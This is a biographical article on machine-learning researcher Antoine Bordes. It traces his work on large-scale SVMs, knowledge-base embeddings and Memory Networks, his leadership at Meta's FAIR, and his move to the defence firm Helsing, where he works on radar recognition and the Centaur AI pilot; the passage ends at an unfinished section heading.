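# Antoine Bordes: a career from machine-learning research to Meta and the defence company Helsing

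## How did Bordes train, and what was his academic research?

Antoine Bordes is a French machine-learning researcher. He studied engineering in Paris, collaborated with the Princeton lab of NEC, a Japanese electronics group, from 2004 to 2009, and received his doctorate from Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris in early 2010. After a postdoc in Montréal, he became a staff researcher in Compiègne for the CNRS, the French national research organisation. In 2014 he left for FAIR, Facebook's (now Meta's) fundamental AI research lab, and later became its co-managing director. In March 2023 he moved to Helsing, a European defence company founded in 2021 that makes military AI software, drones and autonomous aircraft. He is now its chief scientist.

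Bordes's first degree was an engineering degree in physics from ESPCI Paris, according to The Org's *Antoine Bordes*, a profile in a directory of company staff. He began working with NEC in 2004, according to VideoLectures' *Antoine Bordes*, well before he finished his doctorate, and his first three papers came out in 2005. The dblp bibliography *Antoine Bordes* lists six papers up to 2009, all co-written with Léon Bottou of NEC. Jason Weston co-wrote three of them and continued to publish with Bordes until at least 2020.

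Bordes's thesis is titled *New Algorithms for Large-Scale Support Vector Machines*. LIP6, the university's computer science laboratory, lists him among Patrick Gallinari's former doctoral students, along with two of Bordes's later co-authors, Ronan Collobert (2004) and Nicolas Usunier (2006).

### Support vector machines on large data

A support vector machine (SVM) learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into two classes, for instance images of the digit 3 and images of other digits. Each example is a list of numbers, so it can stand as a point in space. Many boundaries may separate the points of one class from those of the other. The SVM uses the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest points on either side, and where the classes overlap it accepts some violations at a price. The boundary can also curve, if a function K called a kernel measures how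 similar two examples are. The finished classifier then gives a new case x the score

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of training example i, αᵢ is a weight found in training, and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the predicted class. Many of the weights are exactly zero. The examples with nonzero weights are the support vectors, and deleting all the others would not change any prediction.

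Nobody knows in advance which examples these will be. A conventional solver treats every weight as an unknown and repeatedly adjusts a few at a time, using kernel values between pairs of examples. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and therefore about 1.8 billion pairs. At four bytes each, the kernel values take up about seven gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory in 2005. Menon notes in *Large-Scale Support Vector Machines* that the training time of traditional methods grows faster than the number of examples, which soon makes large data sets impractical to train on.

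Bordes, Ertekin and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Kernel Classifiers with Online and Active Learning*, asked whether all examples deserve equal attention. An efficient method has to look at each one briefly, but perhaps most of them need no more than that. Their algorithm, LASVM, which Bordes and Şeyda Ertekin wrote with Weston and Bottou, keeps a small set of stored examples, the current support vectors, and goes through the data once. For every new example it does the following:

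1. It checks the example against the current classifier. If the example lies safely on the correct side of the boundary, LASVM drops it. Otherwise it pairs the newcomer with a stored example and adjusts the two weights together, because the SVM's constraints require the weights of the two classes to balance. A newcomer that ends up with a non-zero weight joins the stored set.
2. It goes back to the stored set, picks the pair of examples whose weights are furthest from satisfying the conditions for an optimal solution, and adjusts those.
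3. It throws out stored examples whose weight has dropped to zero and which the boundary, as it now runs, no longer needs.

After the last example, a finishing phase repeats the second and third steps until the remaining weights settle. Bottou (2007) explains in *Fast Kernel Learning Algorithms* that the support vectors summarise the past data so well that revisiting a couple of them after each new example is enough to match, on average, the performance of a full optimisation. The method processes most examples once and then discards them, so it can handle millions.

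In experiments, LASVM reached competitive error rates after one pass and took less time than the leading solvers. An anonymous reviewer of a different paper later objected that stopping a conventional solver early might save as much time. Bordes and colleagues tested this on MNIST with LIBSVM, a widely used SVM program. LIBSVM matched LASVM's speed when they chose the optimal stopping threshold and gave it a very large cache for kernel values, but LASVM remained much faster when memory was short.

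The stored set also allows LASVM to choose which example to process next. If it picks examples close to the current boundary, where labels are most informative, it needs only a fraction of the labels. According to Bottou, this also helps with noisy data, where an ordinary SVM accumulates too many support vectors, and with data where one class is much rarer than the other.

LaRank (2007), by Bordes, Bottou, Gallinari and Weston, extended the same scheme to problems with more than two classes. These are harder to train because each example has a weight for every possible class. SGD-QN (2009), with Bottou and Gallinari, stores no examples. It trains a linear SVM, one with a flat boundary, by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly draws a random example, works out how a small change in each parameter would reduce the error on it, and takes a small step in that direction. A single step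 size works badly when some features vary much more than others, so SGD-QN gives each parameter its own, estimated with little computation from how much the gradient changes when the parameter moves.

The algorithm did not work as intended. A couple of months after publication, two Facebook employees, Jonathan Chang and S. Alex Smith, wrote to Bottou about something odd in the mathematics. *Erratum* (Bordes, Bottou and colleagues, 2010), co-written with Chang and Smith, traced it to a subtle flaw. The algorithm measured the change in the gradient on the same example that had just caused the step, so two quantities that the derivation needed to be independent were not. On dense data, where few features are zero, all the step sizes stayed equal, so the algorithm effectively used the single step size it was supposed to replace.

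By then the flawed version had been a winner of the 2008 PASCAL Large Scale Learning Challenge. According to the erratum, it did well because the data had been carefully rescaled beforehand, and partly because the algorithm could still tune its one step size during training. In the weeks before the competition deadline, the team had tried the obvious repair, which was to measure on the next example instead, but found it significantly worse because the step sizes could increase again. In the corrected version, the step sizes only shrink, each at its own speed. On a task of dividing sentences into phrases, this version reached its best score in 75 seconds, about half the time the flawed version took, but it gained almost nothing on dense data that had already been properly rescaled.

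### From classifiers to knowledge bases

In 2010 Bordes became a postdoctoral fellow at the Université de Montréal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. His research had already begun to shift, and that year he published two papers on connecting language to meaning with Usunier and Weston, one of them also with Collobert. In Montréal he also worked on neural networks more generally. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), by Xavier Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, helped to establish the rectifier as a standard component of deep networks. A rectifier outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. By the time his later papers on knowledge bases appeared, he was at Heudiasyc, a joint laboratory of the CNRS and the Université de Technologie de Compiègne, where he stayed until 2014.

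A knowledge base stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Examples include WordNet, which records how the senses of English words relate to one another, and Freebase, a former collaborative store of general facts. Knowledge bases are precise but awkward to use in a system that learns from statistics, because a program treats "Paris" and "Lyon" as symbols no more alike than "Paris" and "badminton". Embeddings avoid this problem by representing each word, entity or relation as a list of numbers learned from data, which a program can compare by arithmetic.

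In 2011 Bordes published *Learning Structured Embeddings of Knowledge Bases* with Weston, Collobert and Bengio. Their model represents each entity as a vector of 50 numbers and each relation as a pair of matrices, one for the left-hand entity and one for the right. To score a triple, which consists of two entities and a relation, the model multiplies each entity's vector by the matrix for its side and adds up the absolute differences between the two results. A smaller total means a more plausible fact. The relation needs two matrices because most relations have a direction. For example, a lock is part of a door, but not the reverse.

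Training has much in common with the earlier work. The program draws a true triple at random, replaces one of its entities with a random one, and compares the distances of the two triples. If the false triple's distance does not exceed the true one's by at least 1, the program takes a gradient step to widen the gap. The paper cites SVMs as the precedent for the margin, and SGD-QN was designed to speed up this kind of one-example-at-a-time descent.

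To test the model on WordNet, Bordes and colleagues withheld 4,000 facts, removed one entity from each and had the model rank all 55,166 candidates to replace it. The right answer ranked in the top ten for 71.7% of missing left-hand entities and 76.7% of right-hand ones. A baseline that only counted how often entities and relations occurred together scored 0.3% and 1.3%. A version with separate entity vectors for each relation scored about 4%, so the group concluded that generalisation depends on each entity sharing one vector across all its relations.

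That is probably right, but the test favoured shared vectors more than it appears to. The WordNet data contained both "has part" and its reverse, "part of", and both "type of" and its reverse, "has instance". The training set could therefore contain the reverse of a withheld fact, which a model with shared vectors can use and a model with separate ones cannot. On Freebase, the group used facts about people who had died. Most of the 13 relations, such as religion or cause of death, had no reverse, although "parents" and "children" were the reverse of each other. There the same model put the right answer in the top ten only 14.0% of the time. Its guesses could also be odd. For the question of what Everest is part of, with answers from training excluded, a variant of the model ranked North Vietnam first, followed by the Hindu Kush and the Karakoram.

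Two years later the group made the model much simpler. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013), introduced TransE, in which a relation is a single vector r. For a true triple with head h and tail t, the vectors should satisfy

h + r ≈ t

Adding the vector for "capital of" to the vector for Paris should give a vector close to the one for France. The main reason for representing relations as shifts was that knowledge bases are full of hierarchical relations. In a family tree drawn on paper, the step from any parent to the row of children below is roughly the same downward shift. A second reason came from Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google, who had found that word vectors learned from plain text showed regular shifts of this kind between countries and their capitals, although nobody had designed them to.

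The ranking loss for one true triple and one corrupted triple is

max(0, margin + distance of true triple − distance of corrupted triple)

where the distance of a triple is the distance between h + r and t. Suppose that the true triple has a distance of 0.2, the corrupted one 0.9, and the margin is 1. The loss is 1 + 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. The true triple already ranks ahead, but the gap of 0.7 falls short of the margin, so training goes on pulling the true triple together and pushing the false one apart. If the corrupted distance reaches 1.2 while the true one stays put, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. The procedure also holds every entity vector at length 1, since otherwise the program could lower the loss just by inflating the vectors.

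On FB15k, a subset of Freebase with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, TransE ranked the right entity in the top ten 47.1% of the time, against 39.8% for the matrix model of 2011. These figures disregard other true answers that might rank above the one sought, a correction that Bordes and colleagues proposed in the same paper. Later methods have long since passed both figures. The 2013 result was surprising because the matrix model is strictly more expressive, and with one extra dimension it can reproduce anything TransE does. It also had about nine times as many parameters, 7.47 million against 0.81 million. Yet it did worse even on a sample of its own training data, which suggests that the optimiser was failing to find good settings for the matrices. TransE also worked on a larger dataset. Trained on more than 17 million facts, it ranked the right entity in the top ten out of a million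 34% of the time.

The model's simplicity causes problems with one-to-many relations, in which one head has several correct tails. France contains both Paris and Lyon, so the point France + r has to lie close to both cities. If each is within 0.2 of that point, Paris and Lyon are at most 0.4 apart. Suppose the true triple (Paris, capital of, France) also has a distance of 0.2. The false triple (Lyon, capital of, France) then has a distance of at most 0.6, so with a margin of 1 the loss cannot fall below 0.6, however long training runs. The model has to represent one fact less accurately to get the other right, and the same conflict arises with the country's many other cities.

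The FB15k results fit this. For one-to-many relations, TransE found a missing head in the top ten 65.7% of the time and a missing tail only 19.7% of the time. The geometry only partly explains the gap, because the matrix model has no such constraint and found those tails even less often, 14.6% of the time. Picking out one particular answer among many is hard for any method. A relation that runs both ways, such as "sibling of", causes a related difficulty. If h + r ≈ t and t + r ≈ h, then r must be close to zero, and the two siblings end up in nearly the same place. Bordes and colleagues also reported that TransE was not competitive on a small kinship data set, because the particular combination of both entities and the relation matters there.

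By 2014 Bordes and Weston were using such embeddings to answer questions asked in ordinary language, and this work continued at Facebook.

### Awards and the DGA

The Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the French defence procurement agency, partly funded Bordes's doctorate. *Antoine Bordes*, a profile on the French AI news site ActuIA, lists a DGA doctoral scholarship in 2006 and a DGA thesis prize in 2012. There is little evidence that this support led to his later move into defence. The thesis concerns general-purpose algorithms, and the test data for LASVM included handwritten digits, Reuters news stories and forest cover. AFIA, the French association for artificial intelligence, had also awarded the thesis a prize in 2011. The acknowledgements for the work on TransE name the Agence nationale de la recherche, a civilian agency.

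ActuIA also lists the 2007 prize for best student paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, where LaRank was his only paper that year. He received a postdoctoral grant from the Canadian government in 2010, and a faculty research award from Google and a bonus for scientific excellence from the CNRS in 2013.

Bordes's most recent honour is for work from his Compiègne and Montréal years. On 22 January 2026, at its conference in Singapore, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave its Classic Paper Award to Bordes, Weston, Collobert and Bengio for their 2011 paper on structured embeddings, as AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2026 award winners* (2026) reported. Stefanie Tellex and colleagues shared the award for a paper on giving robots instructions in ordinary language. The award goes to the most influential work from a single past year of AAAI's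 own conference, so TransE, which appeared at NIPS, was not eligible.

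## What did he do at Facebook and Meta?

Bordes joined FAIR in 2014, a year after Facebook founded it under Yann LeCun, a French pioneer of neural networks. He stayed for nine years, first as a researcher and later mostly as a manager. His papers from 2014 and 2015 list his address as Facebook's New York office, where he and Weston continued their work on question answering.

### Memory Networks

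At the time, neural networks for text were usually recurrent. A recurrent network processes a text word by word and carries forward only a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises everything so far. By the end of a long story, the summary has often lost the detail needed to answer a question. An improved version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), loses detail more slowly. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) described a system that instead stores each sentence as it arrives and learns in training how to look up the relevant ones.

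The lookup depends on a score for how well two pieces of text, x and y, match:

s(x, y) = Φ(x)ᵀ Uᵀ U Φ(y)

Φ turns a text into an unordered list of its words. The matrix U, learned in training, turns that list into an embedding. Multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the results gives the score, which is high when the embeddings are alike.

In the paper's example, Joe and Fred go to the kitchen, and Joe picks up the milk. Joe then travels to the office, leaves the milk and goes to the bathroom. Where is the milk now? The system has six sentences in store and proceeds as follows:

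1. It scores all six against the question. "Joe left the milk" comes out on top.
2. It scores the stored sentences again, this time against the question and "Joe left the milk" together. The best match is "Joe travelled to the office", the last place Joe went before he put the milk down.
3. It scores every word in its vocabulary against the question and the two retrieved sentences, and outputs the winner, "office".

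No single sentence in the story places the milk in the office, so the system needs two sentences to answer. Their order also matters, because "Joe went to the bathroom" gives Joe's location too and comes later in the story. Weston and colleagues therefore added features that record which of two sentences came earlier. Training uses the same kind of margin as TransE, but with supporting and random sentences instead of true and false triples.

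They tested the system in a simulated world of four characters, three objects and five rooms. On the hardest questions, about objects as well as people, it was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a version that retrieved only one sentence and 29.0% for an LSTM. The comparison with the LSTM was not quite even, because the training data marked which sentences supported each answer, and an LSTM cannot easily use these marks.

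The basic Memory Network had less success with real data. On 14 million facts extracted from web pages, it did about as well as an embedding model that Bordes, Weston and Usunier had published earlier that year, and it needed an added feature for exact word matches to do better. A combination of the web model and the story model could tell where Fred had taken the milk and that milk comes from cows, but it answered "milk taste like milk" when asked what milk tastes like.

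Some later accounts described the approach more generously. According to TNW's *How Facebook's Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020), it could answer questions about the plot of *The Lord of the Rings*. That plot was eleven short sentences in the style of the simulation, such as "Bilbo took the ring". The test was mainly meant to show that the system could handle names it had never seen, by representing each unknown word through the words around it.

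The need for marked sentences was a serious limitation because few real data sets have them. A 2015 successor, the End-to-End Memory Network, didn't need them. *Working Memory Networks* (2018) explains that, instead of choosing a single sentence, the successor used soft attention, which gives every stored sentence a weight and blends the sentences by weight. Training can then adjust the weights from the right answers alone. Attention is also the main ingredient of the transformer, the network design Google researchers introduced in 2017 and today's language models use. The transformer owes more to earlier work on machine translation than to Memory Networks, and it soon replaced both Memory Networks and the LSTM.

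### From toy stories to Wikipedia

Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, built the bAbI tasks to find out which kinds of reasoning a system lacks, because a high score in a toy world reveals little about this. Each of the 20 tasks uses very short stories with questions to test one skill, much as programmers test one function of a program at a time. One task is to count the things that somebody is holding. Another is to guess that Greg, a swan, is white, given that Lily is a white swan. A system passes a task if it gets at least 95% of the answers right after 1,000 training questions.

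The best Memory Network averaged 93%, against 49% for an LSTM, but failed four tasks: counting, listing, relative positions and finding a route between rooms. With up to ten times as many training questions, it passed counting and listing. It still failed the other two, probably because they require searching through possibilities and the model had no procedure for doing so.

The tasks did help locate faults. The original Memory Network got only 47% of yes/no questions right, no better than guessing. It scored answers by adding up matches between pairs of texts, but whether the answer is yes or no depends on the question, the fact and the answer together. TransE had run into a similar problem with kinship data. Once Weston and colleagues gave the Memory Network a nonlinear scoring function, it got every yes/no question right.

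For *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015), Bordes, Usunier and colleagues showed people facts from Freebase and had them write a question for each. The resulting dataset, SimpleQuestions, had 108,442 questions, while the largest comparable set had fewer than 6,000. "What do Jamaican people speak?", for example, can be written as a triple with its object missing, (Jamaica, language spoken, ?). One fact is enough to answer it, so the only difficulty is finding that fact among millions.

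The best models found the right subject and relation 62–63% of the time. For about 86% of the questions, the system's initial shortlist included the right fact, so more errors came from ranking the shortlist than from compiling it. Bordes and colleagues also added millions of facts from Reverb, a messier source, to the memory without retraining the system. It then picked the right answer to 67% of the questions written for Reverb. A system built specifically for Reverb had scored 54%, although the best result on those questions was 73%.

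By 2017 Bordes was moving away from knowledge bases, the kind of database on which he had built his reputation. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote with Weston, points out that knowledge bases are easy for computers to process but have too many gaps to answer questions on every subject. The paper's system, DrQA, takes its answers from the text of more than five million Wikipedia articles. A search component compares the words and word pairs in the question with those in each article, gives rare ones more weight, and returns five articles. A recurrent network then processes their paragraphs and marks where the most likely answer starts and ends.

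On SQuAD, a Stanford set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the network gave the exact answer 69.5% of the time when it was given the right paragraph. When it had to search all of Wikipedia, the figure fell to 27.1%, or 29.8% after training on other question sets too. Searching for articles caused only part of the drop, since the five articles retrieved contained the answer 77.8% of the time. Even when given the right article, the network reached only 49.4%, because a longer text contains more plausible wrong answers. Many of the questions were also ambiguous without the paragraph they were written about.

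Chen and colleagues suggested training the search and the reading together, and FAIR researchers soon took a large step towards this. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which Bordes did not co-write, combined retrieval with a language model that generates the answer rather than copying it from a passage, and set new records on three question-answering tests. The method is now common enough to have its own surveys, such as *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), and chatbots that search the web before answering work on the same principle. Such systems overtook DrQA and Memory Networks long ago, but they still find the relevant text before answering.

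### The Paris laboratory and the management posts

FAIR opened its Paris laboratory in June 2015. Facebook (2015) said it chose Paris for the quality of researchers in France and announced an agreement with INRIA, the French computer science institute. LeCun later told TNW that FAIR had first planned to open in London but chose Paris because DeepMind already dominated London's market for talent. He saw continental Europe as "completely open", with no ambitious laboratory for fundamental AI research.

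Florent Perronnin, formerly of Xerox, started the Paris laboratory with a team of five, according to Gènéthique's *Artificial intelligence* (2015). Bordes took charge later, though the exact date is unclear. An undated biography from XPRIZE, a foundation that runs technology competitions, describes him as the laboratory's manager and credits him with more than 40 papers. Dblp lists 39 journal and conference papers by him at the end of 2016 and 48 at the end of 2018, so the biography probably dates from 2017 or 2018, and he was in charge by then.

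In January 2018 the laboratory had 30 researchers and 10 doctoral students, and Facebook planned to double the number of researchers and quadruple the number of students, according to Quartz. LeCun said the researchers came from 12 countries and that some visas were easier to get in France than in the United States. The same month, LeCun became chief AI scientist and handed the daily running of FAIR to Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive who also took charge of Facebook's applied AI group.

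Sources differ on Bordes's next title. Facebook's programme for an online summit on 30 June 2021 lists him as "Co-Director of FAIR Accel" but does not explain what Accel was. The title suggests that it was a division of FAIR and that he ran it with somebody else. But his biography for the 2025 AI-Pulse conference says he was co-managing director of FAIR itself for his last three years at Meta, which would mean he started that job around 2020. The two jobs may have overlapped, or the later biography may have simplified his role.

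The evidence is firmer for 2 June 2022, when Meta (2022) named Joelle Pineau, Bordes and LeCun as FAIR's leaders. Pineau, a McGill University professor, had joined in 2017 to open the Montréal laboratory. Meta's *Joelle Pineau* gives her title as co-managing director too, so she and Bordes shared the post. In the same announcement, Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs Research, part of its virtual and augmented reality business, and left FAIR's mission unchanged.

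Under Bordes, researchers at the Paris laboratory worked with the Helmholtz centre in Munich to build a model that predicts the effects of drug combinations. With INRIA and Unapei, a French disability organisation, they developed Cap'FALC, a tool that helps rewrite texts for people with intellectual disabilities. Bordes himself co-wrote four papers on text simplification with Louis Martin, who presented Cap'FALC at the 2021 summit. The laboratory is also the home of Faiss, a widely used program for finding similar texts, images or videos in very large collections.

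The laboratory also trained researchers. *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), a study by the consultancy Asterès, counted more than 120 researchers and doctoral students at the laboratory since 2015. Of those who had left, 93% were still in Paris. The count includes two years after Bordes left, and it cannot show how many would have stayed in Paris anyway.

He published less as his responsibilities grew. He had six conference papers in 2017, but only one paper in 2021 and one in 2022, the last listed in dblp.

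### The case for open research

In a July 2019 interview for Calcalist's *Companies Must Invest in Research Unrelated to Their Product, Says Facebook Exec* (2019), Bordes argued that a company that pays only for research related to its products will miss new opportunities. Facebook had no robotics business, for example, but it was studying robots so that it would be ready to enter the field early if it became relevant in a few years. He said that nobody had to know what one project was for, because it was pure science, and that a start-up might find a use for its public code.

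This argument about keeping options open is hard to test, because most options come to nothing and the successes are easier to remember. Faiss is a point in its favour, since Facebook could use this general search tool both to recommend Instagram posts and to catch reposted propaganda videos with slight alterations. But the company also actively looked for ways to use its research. LeCun told Quartz that Pesenti's job existed because somebody had to oversee all of Facebook's AI, including its connection with products. Four years later Meta broke up the central AI organisation because that structure had made it hard to integrate AI deeply into the products.

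LeCun told TNW that Facebook had its own reasons to pay for research that might also benefit start-ups. He said good scientists will not join a company that forbids them to talk about their work. Facebook also lacked the science for much of what it wanted to build, so it gained from anything that sped up the whole field. It risked little by giving its methods away, because few rivals could deploy them on the same scale.

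In the Calcalist interview, Bordes also described the technical goal of building software that does 99% of its learning without human labels. A program might turn a colour photograph black and white, recolour it, and check the result against the original. After enough of this practice, it could learn to recognise cats from a dozen labelled pictures instead of thousands. The field has since moved in that direction, and language models now learn mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which already contains the correct answer.

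Bordes wrongly predicted that deepfakes, fabricated videos or recordings of real people, would soon stop being a problem. He reasoned that the software that makes them leaves digital traces and can also be used to detect them, which he compared to making an antidote from a poison. He had himself worked on image manipulation, co-writing *Fader Networks* (2017), which describes a method for changing chosen attributes of an image. Deepfakes are still a problem in late 2026 and are much easier to make than in 2019.

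The argument's weakness is that a detector can just as well help to train a generator, which then learns to leave fewer traces. In generative adversarial networks, a standard way of making fake images in 2019, one network produced images, another learned to tell them from real ones, and the first improved by learning to fool the second. A detector trained on known generators may also miss the traces of a new one. For some victims, detection comes too late or does not help, because a fake sexual image can humiliate the person it shows even if everybody knows it is fake.

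### Did he lead the team behind LLaMA?

In February 2023, about a month before Bordes moved to Helsing, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models. According to *LLaMA* (2023), the version with 13 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 although it was less than a tenth of the size. In *Intelligent Defense and the AI Revolution*, a blog post for the data company VAST Data, Prickett (2025) wrote that Bordes had led a team of 600 researchers behind Meta's open-source models, including LLaMA.

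That gives him too much credit if it means that he built LLaMA. He is not listed as an author on the paper, and dblp's list of his publications, which runs to September 2024, includes nothing on the models. It is closer to the truth as a description of a manager, because he was one of FAIR's leaders, alongside Pineau, while the work was under way. The figure of 600 could only apply to FAIR as a whole, which had roughly 100 staff at the start of 2018 and would have had to grow sixfold. "Open-source" is also imprecise. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) notes that the first LLaMA's licence allowed research but not commercial use, and Meta opened Llama 2 to businesses only after he had left.

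Pineau, who had directed FAIR since 2023, announced in April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May, according to Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025). LeCun has since left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. AIChief's *Meta Recruits Former DeepMind Director Robert Fergus to Head FAIR* (2025) reported in November 2025 that Meta had chosen Rob Fergus, a former research director at Google DeepMind, to head FAIR.

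## Why did he join Helsing, and what does he lead there?

Helsing was two years old when Bordes left Meta for it. Gundbert Scherf, Torsten Reil and Niklas Köhler founded the company, according to Dina's *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* (2026). Daniel Ek, the founder of Spotify, backed it through the investment firm Prima Materia and co-chairs its board with Tom Enders, a former head of Airbus. At first Helsing wrote software for equipment built by partners such as Saab, Rheinmetall and Airbus. In late 2024 it began making its own strike drones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI Startup Helsing Is Now Making Attack Drones for Europe* (2024), and in June 2025 it bought Grob, a Bavarian maker of light aircraft. In July 2026 it raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion.

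Bordes gave the war in Ukraine as his main reason for joining Helsing. In Bloomberg's *Former Meta AI Executive Bordes Joins European Defense Tech Firm* (2023), he called its outbreak "a big driver" and said that people should not take the survival of democracies for granted. When Helsing (2023) announced his appointment on 15 March, he added that European democracies urgently needed to lead in defence technology and that he believed in Europe's potential when its countries worked together. He called leaving Meta "a tough decision".

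Bordes was still giving much the same reasons in June 2026, when he spoke to first-year students at École Polytechnique, a French engineering school with military status. According to École Polytechnique's *The use of AI in the military must serve to defend our...* (2026), he called the move "a huge leap" because military issues had seemed very distant to him. One student raised the fear of ending up on the wrong side of history. Bordes replied that he would be delighted if nobody ever used Helsing's autonomous systems, but that other powers were developing such technology and Europe could not depend on countries that did not share its values.

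He has also given a more technical reason. In a 2025 talk in Dubai, which Prickett reported, he named defence and healthcare as fields that AI could transform. That reason applies equally to healthcare, so the war was probably why he chose defence.

Bordes started as Helsing's vice president for AI, leading its AI researchers and engineers. He still had that title on 11 June 2025, but by 21 July he was chief scientist, according to Resilience Media's *How Helsing Sees the World* (2025), a report on the company's first press day. Helsing called him chief scientist again in January and June 2026, and there was no sign of a later change by early December.

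### Recognising radars that keep changing

In Dubai, Bordes chose radar recognition on fighter aircraft as his example of what AI can do in defence. A fighter has receivers that pick up the radar signals around it, and the pilot needs to know immediately whether a signal comes from a radar that may be guiding a missile or from a harmless one. Traditional systems compare the frequency and timing of the pulses with a stored list of known radars. This works poorly against "agile emitters", radars that keep changing their frequencies and patterns to avoid recognition, because the new signal may match nothing on the list or match the wrong entry.

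Recognising such a radar is a classification problem, like recognising the handwritten digits on which Bordes tested LASVM. Two recordings of the same radar may look as different as two people's handwriting, so the software has to learn what they have in common. It analyses the received signal and shows the pilot which threat to avoid. It has to run on the aircraft because there is no time to send the data elsewhere.

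Bordes was probably referring to the Eurofighter, though he did not name the aircraft. Köhler told journalists in July 2025 that Helsing's models for the Eurofighter's electronic warfare system ran on the same underlying software as those on its small drones. Helsing's *Latest News* lists an AI upgrade for the Eurofighter in November 2025.

He warned in the talk that it is "very hard to recover if your data is poor from the start". Engineers often hope that merging several poor sources will cancel out their errors, but in his experience this rarely works as well as starting with clean data. For example, suppose that two sensors each classify a radar correctly as hostile or not 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right 64 times, both are wrong 4 times, and they disagree 32 times. If the system has to pick at random when they disagree, it gets 16 of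 those right, for a total of 80, the same as with one sensor. A third sensor, or a measure of how certain each one is, would help, but much less if the same jamming causes errors in all of them.

Bordes still considers merging radar, satellite, visual and acoustic data an important goal. He advises buying better sensors first and labelling the training data precisely. Because careful labelling is expensive, he would reserve it for the cleanest and most representative examples. Prickett's account contains no error rates for the radar software.

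### Centaur, the AI pilot

Centaur is a program that flies a fighter aircraft in combat. Helsing (2024) confirmed the project in June 2024 and said it was meant for both existing and future aircraft. Bordes described the approach as "end-to-end", which in machine learning usually means that one trained system handles everything from sensor readings to actions, instead of a chain of separately designed parts.

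Helsing trains it by reinforcement learning with self-play. In general, this works as follows:

1. The program flies a simulated fight, at first with more or less random manoeuvres.
2. It receives a reward for a good result, such as hitting the opponent or surviving.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network so that the moves that led to rewards become more likely.
4. The opponent is another version of the same program, so it gets harder to beat as the program improves.

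Nobody has to label the right move in each situation, but the AI needs an enormous amount of practice. Stephanie Lingemann, who heads Helsing's air business, said at the press day that an AI pilot can complete a million flight hours in 72 hours, while an experienced human pilot retires with about 5,000. A million hours is about 114 years of nonstop flying, so the simulator gets through about 38 years a day. This is consistent with Bordes's claim of "decades" of experience in as little as 24 hours.

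The comparison with human pilots is a poor measure of skill, however. Reinforcement learning typically needs far more practice than a person does, and if the simulator gets a missile's range wrong, the program trains with that error for a million hours. The simulation used to depend on real recordings of terrain, enemy aircraft and weather. Robert Fink, Helsing's chief technology officer, says in dpa-AFX's *KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* (2026) that users can now enter the terrain, time of day and visibility they want, and a generative model creates the surroundings. This makes training faster and more varied, but a real opponent may still behave differently from a simulated one.

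The first public test of Centaur in a real fighter took place between 28 May and 3 June 2025, when a Saab Gripen E made three flights with it on board. Helsing (2025) says that the pilot switched Centaur on over the Baltic Sea, and that it then had full control of the manoeuvres. The fights were beyond visual range, where pilots cannot see each other and have to rely on sensors. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. Centaur signalled when to fire, but the pilot was left to do the firing.

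For the third flight, Saab (2025) used a real Gripen D with a human pilot as the opponent. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and at one point cut off the data from the command system to see how Centaur performed without it. Marcus Wandt, a Saab test pilot who flew with Centaur, said the team went from defining the scenario to the first flight in less than half a year. He credited this partly to the Gripen's software design, which makes it easy to add new programs.

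Both companies called the flights a success, but neither said who would have won the fights. The flights show that Centaur can control a real fighter with real sensor data, which a simulation could not have shown. Bordes went further and claimed that it already had "human-level capabilities" for controlling aircraft in complex missions. A year later, Helsing described Centaur as an AI pilot that performs beyond human limits.

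The public evidence for the stronger claim comes from simulators at Helsing's own demonstrations. In July 2025 journalists watched two AI-piloted jets fight two retired fighter pilots. One of the AI jets dodged a missile with a turn so late that, according to Lingemann, no human could have calculated it. In September 2026 a former German military pilot and a former Mexican air force pilot lost to Centaur several times. These results make it plausible that Centaur reacts faster than people and often beats them in simulation, but they don't show how it would perform against an unfamiliar enemy, with noisy sensors and jamming.

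Centaur is also the basis of the CA-1 Europa, Helsing's own uncrewed combat aircraft. In September 2025 Helsing showed a full-size model and said the aircraft would first fly in 2027 and enter military service within the following four years, according to Reuters' *Germany's Helsing unveils 'Europa' combat drone* (2025). Großwald's *Helsing Moves From Software Into Hardware With Its Area 9 Lab* gives a target of about 2029 for entering service. Grob's engineers are developing the aircraft, which will be 11 metres long and weigh four tonnes at take-off. In February 2026 Helsing (2026) announced that Hensoldt, a German sensor maker, would supply the aircraft's radar, optical sensors and electronic warfare equipment. Centaur would use data from this equipment to carry out missions.

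On the Gripen, the safety pilot could correct a mistake from the cockpit. The CA-1 has no cockpit, so much more depends on testing and on the people who supervise it remotely. Bordes told the Polytechnique students that it was hard to imagine AI alone piloting fighter jets. He expects mixed fleets with more aircraft and fewer pilots in the air, who would step in only when necessary.

### Area 9 and the RX-1 robot

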